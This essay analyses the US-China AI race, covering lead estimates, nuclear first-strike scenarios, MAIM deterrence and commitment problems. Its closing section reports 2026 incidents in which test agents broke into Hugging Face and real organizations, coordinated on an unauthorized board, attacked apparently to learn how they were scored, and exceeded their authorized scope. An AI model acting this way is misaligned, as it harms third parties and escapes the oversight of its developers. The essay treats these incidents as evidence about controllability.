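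The gap also changes quickly. According to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026), that same model, Kimi K3, ranked third in the world in July but had fallen to ninth by mid-September. The China specialist Samm Sacks told the newspaper that the American lead was "narrow and fragile." Later in the autumn, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cited an Epoch estimate of six to seven months and suggested that the gap might grow to nine, as Washington closed loopholes in chip rental and American companies made it harder to train on their models' answers. The nine-month figure is a trade journalist's projection and deserves less weight than the measurements.

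On May 29, 2026, Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. This lag is easy to confuse with Epoch's figures for the gap between countries, because the leading closed models are American and many of the best open ones are Chinese. But Google and OpenAI have also released open-weight models, and Alibaba keeps some of its best models closed. The four-month lag is more useful for forecasting proliferation, since anyone can download an open model, including governments that could never have trained it.

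The four-month estimate may also be too low. *How far behind are open models*, which compared results on public and private tests, suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. Measuring the gap in months is also imprecise. The average gap was eight points on Epoch AI's index, and Epoch finds that the frontier rises by 14 points a year. At that pace, eight points would take about seven months rather than four. The estimates can differ because progress comes in jumps, so the time since closed models passed a given score may not match the time needed to reach the next one.

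If AI made military research ten times as fast, a seven-month lead would give the United States a little under six years of ordinary military progress, and a nine-month lead would give it seven and a half. That would be a serious advantage, but much smaller than the one over Iraq. To turn seven months into 20 years, AI would have to make research about 34 times as fast.

These tests leave out unreleased models and computing power. The country with more chips can run more automated researchers, even if its models are no better. Tom's Hardware lists Huawei's next AI chip at 2 petaflops (2,000 trillion operations a second) in its fastest mode and Nvidia's newest at 50. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, agrees with Amodei that China's constraint is chips, not electricity. If so, the US lead may last longer than Aschenbrenner feared.

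Qian also asked people in Washington how large a lead over China would be enough. Nobody had a clear answer, though several had said that a larger lead would make them comfortable with slowing down. If a government cannot say how large a lead it needs, it will also find it hard to tell when its lead is decisive.

### Submarines, mobile launchers and missile defense

Nuclear deterrence works if a country can absorb a surprise attack and still do unbearable damage in return. An attacker can defeat deterrence only by removing the victim's ability or will to retaliate, or by making the retaliation harmless. Pimpale asks whether AI could give the United States or China the ability to do this by the mid-2030s. The AI in this scenario is not superintelligent, but it does most routine office work and programming, and makes known but expensive technologies cheap enough to build in large numbers.

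The most feasible attack would come without warning in peacetime. Missile silos never move, and in peacetime Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in garrisons, while most of a country's submarines and bombers are at their bases. The attacker would therefore have to find only the few submarines at sea, while destroying everything else before the victim could respond. Missiles fired from submarines near the coast could arrive in under 10 minutes, and Pimpale estimates that leaders would need at least 15 to assess an attack and order a counterstrike.

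AI might find submarines by picking out faint signals from many kinds of sensor at once. Pruet and colleagues mention superconducting sensors as one possible route. These can detect the magnetic disturbance of a metal hull but need extreme cold, and researchers are using AI to look for materials that would work at higher temperatures. Nobody has confirmed a breakthrough. Pimpale suggests finding mobile launchers with constellations of radar and optical satellites, using AI to read the images. The defender could counter the satellites fairly quickly with tunnels and decoys.

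Suppose an American attack had a 95 percent chance of finding and sinking each of three Chinese submarines at sea. At least one would survive in about one case in seven. A Chinese missile submarine carries 12 missiles. The United States has 44 interceptors for long-range missiles, and Pimpale gives each a 55 percent chance of success. If a surviving submarine launched all 12 missiles with one warhead each, and the United States fired all 44 interceptors at them, the chance that at least one warhead got through would be about 51 percent. A 90 percent chance of stopping all 12 would take 72 interceptors, and far more if a decoy that fooled one interceptor also fooled the others.

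For this reason, the scheme depends on missile defense. Pimpale imagines that AI could cut costs enough for a superpower to afford thousands of cheap interceptors on the ground and about 100,000 in orbit. No one has shown that AI can do this, and the orbital interceptors would be hard to hide, although an attacker might disguise some of them as data centers in space. Pimpale estimates that a country would need two to five years to turn a sufficient lead into the ability to strike. The analysis is self-published, and it is openly qualitative because much of the relevant data is secret. If the estimate is roughly right, a lead of several months would have to last or grow for years before it could threaten a nuclear power.

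During that time, the defender could build more warheads, keep more submarines at sea, move launchers out of their garrisons or prepare to fire as soon as it detected incoming missiles. That last option would make an accidental war more likely, because warning systems have given false alarms before. Pimpale thinks the attacker's better AI would let it answer each countermeasure faster than the defender could invent the next, but concedes that preserving the ability to retaliate is usually easier than building a complete defense.

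The attacker also could not rehearse the whole operation. It could track submarines for months and test its interceptors on its own missiles, but it could find out whether everything worked together only by starting a nuclear war. A secret American study in 1983 concluded that, under generous assumptions, new missiles might destroy all 1,398 Soviet silos, and that the Navy could track almost all Soviet missile submarines. No president acted on the study. Leaders who could lose several cities if one assumption was wrong would need much stronger evidence before attacking.

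The leading country could avoid a first strike by revealing its weapons and demanding surrender. The rival might give in if it believed the threat, but it would also learn what to defend against. Keeping the weapons secret would preserve the surprise, but the rival would have no reason to surrender to them until they were used. Pimpale suggests that very accurate weapons with small warheads could cut civilian deaths from millions to tens of thousands, which might make political leaders more willing to attack by removing one of the main moral restraints on a first strike.

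### Outgrowing everyone else

A country might also come to dominate without attacking anyone. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers whether the leader in AI could grow until every other country's economy was negligible by comparison. At present, if two countries grow at the same percentage rate, the ratio between their economies stays constant. AGI could change this, because a country could spend its output on robots and AI workers, which would produce more output to spend on more workers. The growth rate would then rise as the economy grew.

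In Forethought's simplest model, a country that starts with output Y₀ has, after time *t*, an output of

Y(t) = Y₀ ÷ (1 − kY₀t),

where *k* is a constant and each country's growth rate is proportional to its size. Suppose that one economy has 60 percent of world output and the other has 40. When the larger has grown tenfold, the smaller has grown only two and a half times, and the larger has 86 percent of the total. By the time the larger has grown a hundredfold, it has 98 percent. (Most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth significantly, as Forethought acknowledges.)

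Trade could keep a lead in AI from being decisive, because countries that trade freely grow as one economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if all other countries had the same AI and traded with one another, they would outgrow it. To outgrow them, it would first need more than half of world output. Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and Forethought thinks a comparable rise could take the United States to about 70 percent. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half. Cutting off trade would hurt the leader, since no country can make advanced chips alone, but it might accept a temporary loss if its economy was going to double within a year or less.

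Other countries can copy the leader's technology, which Forethought finds the most convincing objection to the idea that a lead in AI would be decisive. The leader has to invent each technology, while followers can buy a robot and take it apart, or train their own models on a leading model's answers. OpenAI made its o1 model easier to reproduce just by announcing it and publishing a graph of how its performance improved with more computing. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States. American AI companies would make the most money by renting AI to them, so the new machines might be built largely in Germany or Japan, where local companies could learn how to make them.

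Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow everyone else, but only with a determined and coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. The US government would have to bar American companies from many profitable sales. The most likely version of this effort is an American-led bloc that shuts out authoritarian countries by extending today's controls on chips, which would resemble Amodei's coalition. A small group that had seized power could also stop the spread, since it would care less about the prosperity its citizens gave up.

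A commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* replied that leaks would become rarer once AI did all the research, because no human employee would know the secrets and no human spy could be hired to learn them. That is reasonable for spying on a laboratory, but it doesn't cover leaks through products that foreign customers already own. The commenter also assumed that nobody would attack the leader or impose a severe embargo, and Forethought likewise leaves military intervention out of its analysis. Rivals would be able to see the leader growing from half of world output to nearly all of it for years, if not decades, before they became powerless.

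### The American nuclear monopoly

The American atomic monopoly, which lasted just over four years, from July 1945 to August 1949, is the best historical test of how much a lead matters. Aschenbrenner thinks a shorter lead in AI would be decisive.

The United States had only nine atomic bombs in the middle of 1946, 13 a year later and 50 in the middle of 1948. It kept them in pieces, and a team of 39 men needed more than two days to put one together. The Air Force had about 30 bombers fitted to carry them. By 1949 the stockpile had grown to about 170, but in May of that year a military committee under General Hubert Harmon found that even a successful atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would not by itself make Moscow surrender. The committee expected the attack to kill as many as 2.7 million people and destroy 30 to 40 percent of Soviet industry. The Red Army could still have advanced into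 Western Europe.

The United States could not dictate terms to the Soviet Union even when it was the only country with nuclear weapons. In June 1948, Stalin blockaded West Berlin even though he had no bomb. The United States moved B-29 bombers to Britain as a warning, though these planes could not carry atomic weapons, and supplied the city by air until he lifted the blockade eleven months later. The American bomb may still have discouraged him from shooting down the transport planes.

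Some people wanted the United States to use its advantage while it lasted. In 1946 General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, wrote that if the United States were ruthlessly realistic, it would destroy the ability of any country it didn't trust to build atomic weapons before that country became a threat. The British philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war if it refused international control. As Pimpale notes, senior American officers continued to argue for preventive war into the 1950s, but the idea never got beyond a strategy exercise.

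Truman and Eisenhower rejected preventive war for several reasons. The Harmon committee's findings implied that the United States might have to fight a long land war after using its bombs, but the country had cut its armed forces from about 12 million people in 1945 to 1.6 million in 1947. NSC-68, a National Security Council study from April 1950, warned that a surprise attack on the Soviet Union would not force the Kremlin to surrender and would be morally repugnant to many Americans. Truman said publicly that year that preventive war was a weapon of dictators. Eisenhower was appalled by the number of people such a war would kill.

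The United States probably came closer to a decisive advantage after its nuclear monopoly had ended. By 1953 it had more than 1,000 warheads and many more bombers that could deliver them, while the Soviet Union had roughly 120 warheads and few means of reaching America. Having enough warheads and bombers mattered more than being the only country with the weapon. A country leading in AI could face a similar delay between inventing new weapons and building enough of them to dominate a rival, and the rival might have some of its own by then.

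### The Baruch Plan and the treaty that came later

The United States tried to use its atomic monopoly to establish international control. In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations. Under the plan, an international authority would own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic work, from uranium mining onward, and inspect all countries. No government could veto the punishment of violators. The United States would hand over its knowledge in stages and give up its bombs once the controls were working.

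The Soviet Union replied that countries should ban the weapons and destroy existing ones before setting up controls. The American plan would have required Moscow to open its territory and stop its own program while the United States still had bombs. Under the Soviet plan, Washington would have disarmed before anyone could check whether Moscow was secretly building a bomb, which it was. In July, while the talks continued, the United States tested two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll. The UN commission approved the American plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it could not take effect without Soviet agreement.

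The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on August 29, 1949. Spies inside the Manhattan Project had given it the design of the Nagasaki bomb, which it copied closely. The CIA had considered mid-1953 the most probable date for a first Soviet test, so American leaders had overestimated how long their lead would last.

Aschenbrenner writes in *Situational Awareness* that America took the lead in nuclear weapons and used it to enforce safety norms on the rest of the world, and that this is the only approach shown to work. The dates do not support this, because countries signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, nineteen years after the American monopoly ended. By then Britain, France and China had also tested bombs, and the two superpowers could destroy each other. The superpowers agreed on the treaty largely because both wanted to keep other countries from getting the weapons. It is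 therefore a precedent for two rivals jointly restraining other countries. American power and security guarantees then helped persuade countries such as West Germany to join. When the United States still had its monopoly, it asked the Soviet Union to forgo nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union refused.

Aschenbrenner could answer that the Baruch Plan failed because the American advantage was too small, and that Stalin would have accepted it if the United States had been able to disarm him without losses. That may be true, but then the history contains no example of the bargain Aschenbrenner proposes, and he would have to drop his claim that it has worked before.

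### Where the comparison breaks down

Several differences suggest that a lead in AI may be worth more than the atomic monopoly was. AI could speed up research in every field, including AI itself, whereas atomic bombs did not help American scientists invent other weapons. Bombs were scarce because each one needed plutonium or enriched uranium that took months to make, but a developer can copy a finished AI system onto every chip it has. Nuclear weapons are also poorly suited to controlling people, since they mostly destroy what the user might want to rule. AI might allow a country to disable an army or police a conquered population with far fewer deaths, so a leader who would never bomb 70 cities might be willing to use it.

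Other differences suggest that an AI lead would be less decisive than the American atomic monopoly. In 1946 the Soviet Union had no atomic bombs, while China already has capable AI and is some months behind the United States. The Soviet Union had the bomb's design by 1945 but still needed four years to build the reactors and factories, whereas a country that stole model weights could use them as soon as it had chips to run them. Hiroshima had also shown Stalin what the bomb could do. A government with an AI lead might have no comparable proof of its power, so its rival might reasonably think it was bluffing. Most importantly, the Soviet Union could not retaliate with atomic weapons while the American monopoly lasted. China has several hundred nuclear warheads, and would still have them during the years the United States spent trying to make them useless.

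## How rivals would respond to a state seeking a decisive lead

A government that saw its nuclear deterrent losing value over several years could act before the deterrent became useless. It could negotiate, steal the leader's work, speed up its own, or attack while it still had the means. Its choice would depend largely on what it thought a finished superintelligence could do. The more decisive it expected the lead to be, the more reason it would have to stop another country from gaining it.

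### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, build an argument against racing from this point. They grant the advocates' two main assumptions: that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers, and that governments understand this and act above all to survive. Then they ask what else follows. (If either assumption is false their argument loses most of its force, but so does the case for a crash program.)

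Seeking a decisive lead risks provoking a war. If Chinese leaders share Aschenbrenner's beliefs, they will see an American project as a threat to their country's survival that they must stop before it succeeds, because they could not resist it afterward. All-out nuclear war would be no better for them than defeat. But they might prefer to risk a limited attack on data centers and chip factories, using hacking, conventional missiles or even small nuclear weapons, if they expected Washington to limit its response too. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about a race to transformative AI in which the countries that were behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict. The result shows what the players found plausible, but a real government with cities to lose might be more cautious.

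They see only three ways to race without this risk. The rival might not understand what superintelligence would mean, but then it isn't racing, and the United States has no need to race either. The project might stay secret, which is unlikely for something so large. Or the rival might hold off because it thinks it can still win, which requires a race so close that neither side has time for safety. A race that close rules out the two-year margin Aschenbrenner wants. A leader with such a margin would have time to be careful, but its rival would have little hope of catching up and so more reason to attack.

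Good security can keep foreign spies from copying the project's work and erasing its lead, but a rival that can't steal the work may conclude that force is the only means it has left. Moving the work to one guarded site also gives an attacker a single target.

China might not attack an American AGI project. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), the RAND political scientist Karl Mueller suggests that China could choose to be a "fast follower", content to let Americans reach AGI first because it expects to make better use of the technology. An attack would then destroy research that Chinese spies hoped to copy. Chinese leaders might also doubt that the US government could control and use an AGI built by a private laboratory. A national project would remove that doubt, so it could alarm them more than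 the same work in a company.

Another contributor, the political scientist James Fearon, argues that AGI will not let anyone safely invade or coerce a well-prepared nuclear power, so states have less reason to take extreme measures to keep a rival from getting it first. Mueller in effect replies that leaders act on what they believe, so a government could start a war to prevent a disarming strike that was never technically possible.

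The racing argument also makes loss of control look worse, because an AI that could defeat any army could also defeat its owner's. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is, but the argument implies that racing raises the chance. Other countries would copy gradual improvements or interfere in time, so a lead is most likely to become decisive if capability jumps suddenly. Developers would then have the least time to find out whether methods that controlled last month's system still worked on the new one. Competition would meanwhile push them to move people and chips from safety to capability. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025), a shorter version of the argument, adds that military secrecy would keep outside researchers from helping.

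Finally, whoever controlled such a system would have the same power over Americans, so the country could lose the democracy it was trying to protect even if it won the race.

### Whether racing is a prisoner's dilemma

An advocate can concede all this and still think that the United States has no choice. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, American leaders see a 10 percent chance of losing control of a superintelligence that they build, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if they don't. If they regard a Chinese superintelligence as no better than an uncontrolled one, they will build. But the example leaves out the attack that building might provoke. If building also carried a 15 percent chance of an equally disastrous war, the total chance of disaster would be 1 − 0.9 × 0.85, or 23.5 percent, slightly higher than the 20 percent risk of holding back.

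Each side's best choice depends on what the other will do. The table gives illustrative payoffs to the United States, and China's are the same with the roles reversed.

| | China refrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States refrains | 4 | 0 |
| United States races | 3 | 1 |

Let *p* be the probability that China refrains. Refraining is then worth 4p to the United States on average, and racing is worth

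3p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 2p.

Refraining is better when 4*p* is greater than 1 + 2*p*, that is, when *p* is above one half. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma. Each country prefers to refrain if it expects the other to, and to race if it doesn't. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, and the practical problem is to build enough confidence to reach mutual restraint, the better outcome.

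Now suppose that the payoff for racing alone is 5 instead of 3. Racing is then worth 5p + 1(1 − p), or 1 + 4p, which is always one more than the 4p from refraining. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country races even if it is certain that the other will refrain, and both end up with 1 when they could have had 4. Trust doesn't help, and an agreement would hold only if penalties for breaking it changed the payoffs.

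Katzke and Futerman say that an AI race is a trust dilemma. They assign payoffs of 10 to mutual restraint, 2 to racing alone, 1 to both racing, and 0 to refraining while the other races. (Their table swaps the 2 and the 0, but only this order fits their text.) With these payoffs, a state does better by refraining if the probability that its rival refrains is above one in nine. They therefore think inspections could work even if they were far from perfect. But they chose the payoffs to illustrate their conclusion, and an advocate of racing could choose different ones.

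The dispute is therefore over the value of winning alone. If that value is *V* and the other payoffs stay at 4, 1 and 0, refraining is better when

p > 1 ÷ (5 − V),

and no amount of trust is enough once *V* reaches 4. One way to estimate *V* is to ask how likely a lone racer is to avoid war, keep control of its AI and remain a democracy. Suppose that a victory with all three is worth 10 and that failing at any of them is worth 0. If the chance of success at each is 70 percent, *V* is 10 × 0.7³, or about 3.4, and refraining makes sense if the rival is at least 64 percent likely to do the same. If each chance is 80 percent, *V* is about 5.1 and the United States should race whatever China does. A difference of ten points in three guesses, none of which anyone can check, reverses the advice.

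One objection is that states don't have payoffs of their own, and that rulers and citizens may value winning differently. A leader might be equally happy to win without democracy because he would be in charge. With the chances still at 70 percent, winning alone would be worth 10 × 0.7², or 4.9, to him, since he needs success at only two of the three. He would race even if he fully trusted the other side, while his citizens would prefer mutual restraint. The danger to democracy, which Katzke and Futerman count as a reason not to race, could attract the people making the decision. Commercial incentives can work similarly, since a company keeps the profits from a more capable model but bears only a small part of the risk. But a ruler who is already secure might fear losing power to the engineers or generals who ran the AI.

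How confident a state must be in its rival's restraint before refraining itself also depends on how bad it is to be left behind. If superintelligence is decisive, refraining while a rival races might be worth −10 rather than 0. In the original example, the United States would then need to be about 92 percent sure that China would refrain. Katzke and Futerman could answer that a race in which both sides risk war and loss of control is nearly as bad as defeat. If mutual racing is worth −8, the figure falls to 67 percent. Both figures are higher than the paper's one in nine.

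Whether inspections could provide it is also in dispute. Katzke and Futerman rely on a theory by political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who found that arms control works best when inspectors can easily tell military technology from civilian technology and when the technology is not woven into the rest of the economy. Inspectors can then check compliance without learning many other secrets. General-purpose AI meets neither condition, but Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would meet both, because it would need unusually large data centers and nobody would yet depend on its product.

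Vaynman and Volpe are less hopeful in their chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues. They place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control and suggest that leading states and companies form a cartel to enforce standards that distinguish military from civilian AI, such as watermarks or separate hardware. If superintelligence arrives through a series of commercial models, each a little better at research than the last, inspectors will have no separate project to find. Frontier AI has developed in roughly this way so far, which supports their view. China might also be able to hide a data center in a factory that already uses a lot of electricity.

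### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect rivals to respond with force, and want to use that threat to promote stability. When they published *Superintelligence Strategy* in March 2025, Eric Schmidt was a former chief executive of Google and Alexandr Wang was running the data company Scale AI. They describe a deterrent they call mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), in which any state that makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance can expect its rivals to sabotage the project.

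They reason that a rival has cause to act whether or not the leader can control a superintelligence, because a leader that keeps control can dominate everyone else and one that loses control endangers everyone. The rival could start by covertly interfering with training runs, then escalate to open cyberattacks, missile strikes on data centers, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. A government that foresees this would have little reason to spend a fortune on a project that others will wreck.

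MAIM is partly a prediction and partly a policy. Hendrycks and colleagues think the great powers are already close to this situation because data centers are big and fragile. They want governments to make it safer by agreeing in advance which projects would provoke an attack, building data centers far from cities, and using the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections. They also want to keep advanced chips and dangerous capabilities away from terrorists, and to strengthen the American AI industry so the country does not fall behind.

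*Superintelligence Strategy* argues against a Manhattan Project for AI on these grounds. It describes a compound in the American desert where the government gathers chips and researchers with the declared aim of monopolizing superintelligence. Satellites would see it, missiles could reach it, and many of the scientists it needed would be Chinese citizens. The paper argues that China would not wait for the United States to dictate terms, or to find out whether the Americans could control what they had built. A plan for a monopoly assumes that other powers will accept permanent inferiority while they can still prevent it.

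The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which each superpower could destroy the other even after absorbing a surprise attack. That condition was stable because neither side could gain by striking first. RAND's Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that MAIM reverses this logic because it requires each side to always be ready to strike first.

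### When to strike, and what sabotage would achieve

A threat deters only if the other side knows what will trigger it. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), which represents its author's views and not those of the whole institute, checks the proposal against seven conditions for deterrence and finds it weakest on this one. Hendrycks has suggested drawing the line at fully automated AI research, meaning thousands of AI systems improving AI without human help. He expects this process to take months and be visible from outside. If it took weeks, a rival might detect it too late, and even if it took months, the rival would be reacting at the last possible moment.

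A red line set earlier in AI development would leave more time to respond but would be harder to define. A model that writes better software is usually also better at AI research, so a government can't forbid one without restricting the other. Developers often can't predict what their next model will be able to do, and may discover new abilities after training it. Foreign spies would know even less. A state could also approach the line in many small steps, none of which seemed to justify a war.

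The threat is supposed to force countries to accept inspections. The MIRI essay points out that this is circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to punish violations it can't see, but it would need the threat to get the access to see them. It could threaten some other target until the rival opened its data centers, but that would be ordinary blackmail between nuclear powers. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) also concludes that a rival's progress is harder to monitor than the proposal assumes.

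Mistakes would then be likely. Suppose two countries are watching each other, and each has a 5 percent chance every year of wrongly concluding that the other has crossed the line. Over five years, the chance of at least one such mistake is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) warns of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror" in which each side studies the other's research with near-paranoid intensity.

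Sabotage might also fail to stop the project. Developers save copies of a model as they train it, so if a hacker corrupts a training run, the developers mostly lose the work done since the last good copy. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11 percent of those it could have. If each attack sets a project back by a month and the rival manages three attacks a year, two years of work takes 32 months. When both countries do this, their relative positions hardly change. The MIRI essay reports this pattern from tabletop exercises in which American and Chinese teams regularly sabotaged each other and carried on building AI.

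A government that only delayed its rival's project would be under pressure to try something more violent. Yet Mazarr doubts that either the United States or China could destroy the hundreds of relevant targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. He also points out that a country that reached superintelligence before it was attacked might be able to block the attack. MAIM would then give each side a reason to build superintelligence sooner.

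These objections are stronger against MAIM as a policy than as a prediction. A state may attack even if the attack is unlikely to succeed and likely to start a larger war, particularly if it thinks the alternative is subjugation. Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* treats the prediction that great powers will fear for their survival as the starting point of the whole argument. Some critics doubt even this prediction, because they think governments may lack the foresight to consider drastic measures in time. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that national security officials will understand the stakes, and that even the leading state's allies would be alarmed if it let AI systems design their successors with little supervision. The US and Chinese governments were slow to react to early AI progress, but both now discuss superintelligence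 at presidential summits, which makes the critics' view less plausible than it was in 2025.

The critics propose different remedies. The MIRI essay moves the line back to things outsiders can count, such as chip factories and large concentrations of computing power. This would bring MAIM close to an agreed halt enforced by sabotage. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small, uneven advances, so that no single moment will justify an attack. He would have the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI programs, while each kept pace with the other and dispersed or hardened its data centers. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, similarly recommend resilience without trying to win the race or slow it.

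Researchers disagree about whether slower progress would be safer. Political scientist Sarah Kreps, in the opening chapter of the volume she wrote with colleagues, thinks the greatest danger is a long period when nobody can tell how far a rival has got, and that a faster and more open race might be more stable. In the next chapter, former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage argues that speed itself causes accidents because competitors neglect safety and security. They could both be right about the dangers, in which case slow and open development would be best, but a race discourages it.

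A country that hides and hardens its data centers is harder to attack, but it can also pursue dominance more safely. The preparations would look the same from abroad whatever the country intended, so China would have to judge whether the United States was protecting an ordinary industry or a bid for a decisive lead. A declared national project would make China more likely to conclude the latter.

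### Why a rival would wait for peace terms

Aschenbrenner would offer China generous terms, but only once an American victory was clear. China may well accept them when it can no longer resist. But the offer would come too late to prevent an attack, because China would have no guarantee of its future terms while it could still do serious damage.

Two states might both prefer a peaceful bargain, but if one is about to become much stronger, it can't bind itself to honor the bargain afterward. The other state may then fight before that happens, even though it finds the terms acceptable. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, and Fearon made it famous in a 1995 article on the causes of war.

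Suppose, using invented numbers, that attacking now is worth 30 to China after subtracting the damage it would suffer. Waiting is worth 45 if the United States keeps its promises and 5 if it doesn't. If *q* is the probability that the United States keeps them, waiting is worth 5 + 40*q*, which exceeds 30 only if *q* is above 62.5 percent. One trustworthy president would not be enough, because every later president would have to keep the promises too. If the promises have a 90 percent chance of surviving each presidential term, their chance of surviving five terms is 0.9⁵, or 59 percent, which is below that threshold.

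Governments can learn from two countries that gave up nuclear weapons, or the pursuit of them, and were later attacked. In 1994 Ukraine agreed to give up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory, and Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect its borders. Russia seized Crimea twenty years later. Muammar Gaddafi abandoned Libya's nuclear and chemical weapons programs in 2003, and in 2011 NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow him. North Korean officials have often cited Libya as a reason to keep their own weapons.

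Some victors have behaved well. The United States restored Japan's sovereignty in 1952 and West Germany's in 1955, after helping to rebuild both. It also did not attack the Soviet Union while only the United States had nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner could reasonably cite this record. But Washington had practical reasons to treat Japan and West Germany well, because it wanted them as allies against Moscow. A state with automated factories and an army of machines might not need allies, so it might not have the same reasons to treat other countries well.

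Concern for its reputation would do little to restrain a state that had won a decisive lead. Governments usually keep promises partly so that others will believe the next one, but a country that could impose its will would lose little by breaking its word. American law would not reassure Beijing much either, since Congress can override a treaty and Chinese citizens cannot vote against the members who do.

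Engineers might try to build the promise into the AI by training it to refuse orders to attack a country that kept its side of the deal. China would then need to inspect the training and confirm that the system had no hidden loyalty and that nobody could retrain it later. No one can yet prove these things about an advanced model, and the inspection might show China how to build one.

The United States could give rivals more reason to wait rather than attack by sharing medical and energy technology during the race, since it could not easily take back knowledge it had already shared. This fits what Mueller calls reassurance and reward, as opposed to defending against an attack or threatening retaliation. However, sharing technology would not limit what the winner of the race could do.

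The most effective restraints on the United States would leave China with power. China could keep a secure nuclear arsenal, run AI of similar quality, or hold a switch that could shut down part of the American system. Any of these would let China retaliate if the United States broke a promise. But that ability to retaliate would also make the American advantage less than decisive, which Aschenbrenner does not want.

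A rival might still wait for other reasons, such as thinking that an attack would be suicidal, hoping to steal the result, or doubting that the lead will matter as much as Americans claim. According to Mazarr, most accounts of official thinking in China suggest that its experts see a gradual competition in which applying AI widely matters as much as having the best model. This view explains Beijing's patience so far better than trust in American intentions does. It also means that Beijing's patience could end if the United States proved that its lead was decisive, which it would have to do for China to accept terms as the loser.

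### Whether anyone wins if control fails

All these calculations assume that the winner can control what it builds. Tegmark rejects that assumption in *The AGI Entente Delusion*. He calls the contest a suicide race because both sides lose if either builds a superintelligence before anyone knows how to control it. This claim is stronger than Katzke and Futerman's. It requires the view that developers will probably not solve the control problem in time, which Katzke and Futerman avoid taking.

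If Tegmark is right, winning the AGI race is worth about as much as losing it. He concludes that each government has a selfish reason to stop its own companies from building AGI, with or without a treaty, much as it would stop them from selling an unsafe drug. A government that accepts this argument would no longer be tempted to race, but it would be exposed to a rival that is less worried. Aschenbrenner, by contrast, expects a two-year lead to leave enough time to solve the safety problem.

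Several events in 2026 are evidence about how hard advanced AI will be to control. In July, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seem to have attacked mainly to find out how the test was scored. At the end of July, Anadolu Agency reported Anthropic's disclosure that its models had breached three real organizations during misconfigured security tests. In September, according to Reuters, OpenAI shelved the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, that had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope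 in internal tests.

None of these systems was a superintelligence, and the companies contained them. Poorly designed tests explain some of what happened. But the incidents occurred at two of the best-funded laboratories in the world, and OpenAI didn't trace the July attack to its own agents until four days after Hugging Face made it public. The incidents are fairly good evidence that developers don't yet reliably control the agents they have, and weaker evidence about whether they could control a superintelligence.

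The aftermath partly supports the optimists. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks, and Anthropic suspended some of its riskier work for longer, so competition does not always prevent a developer from stopping. But those pauses were much shorter than the six months Aschenbrenner imagines, and neither company thought a hostile army would benefit from the delay.

Such an incident could also start the conflict that a race makes more likely. An agent that broke into a Chinese military network without being told to would look much like an American cyberattack, and Chinese officers expecting sabotage might not wait for an explanation. The new incident channel would help only if the developer had already noticed what its agents were doing.
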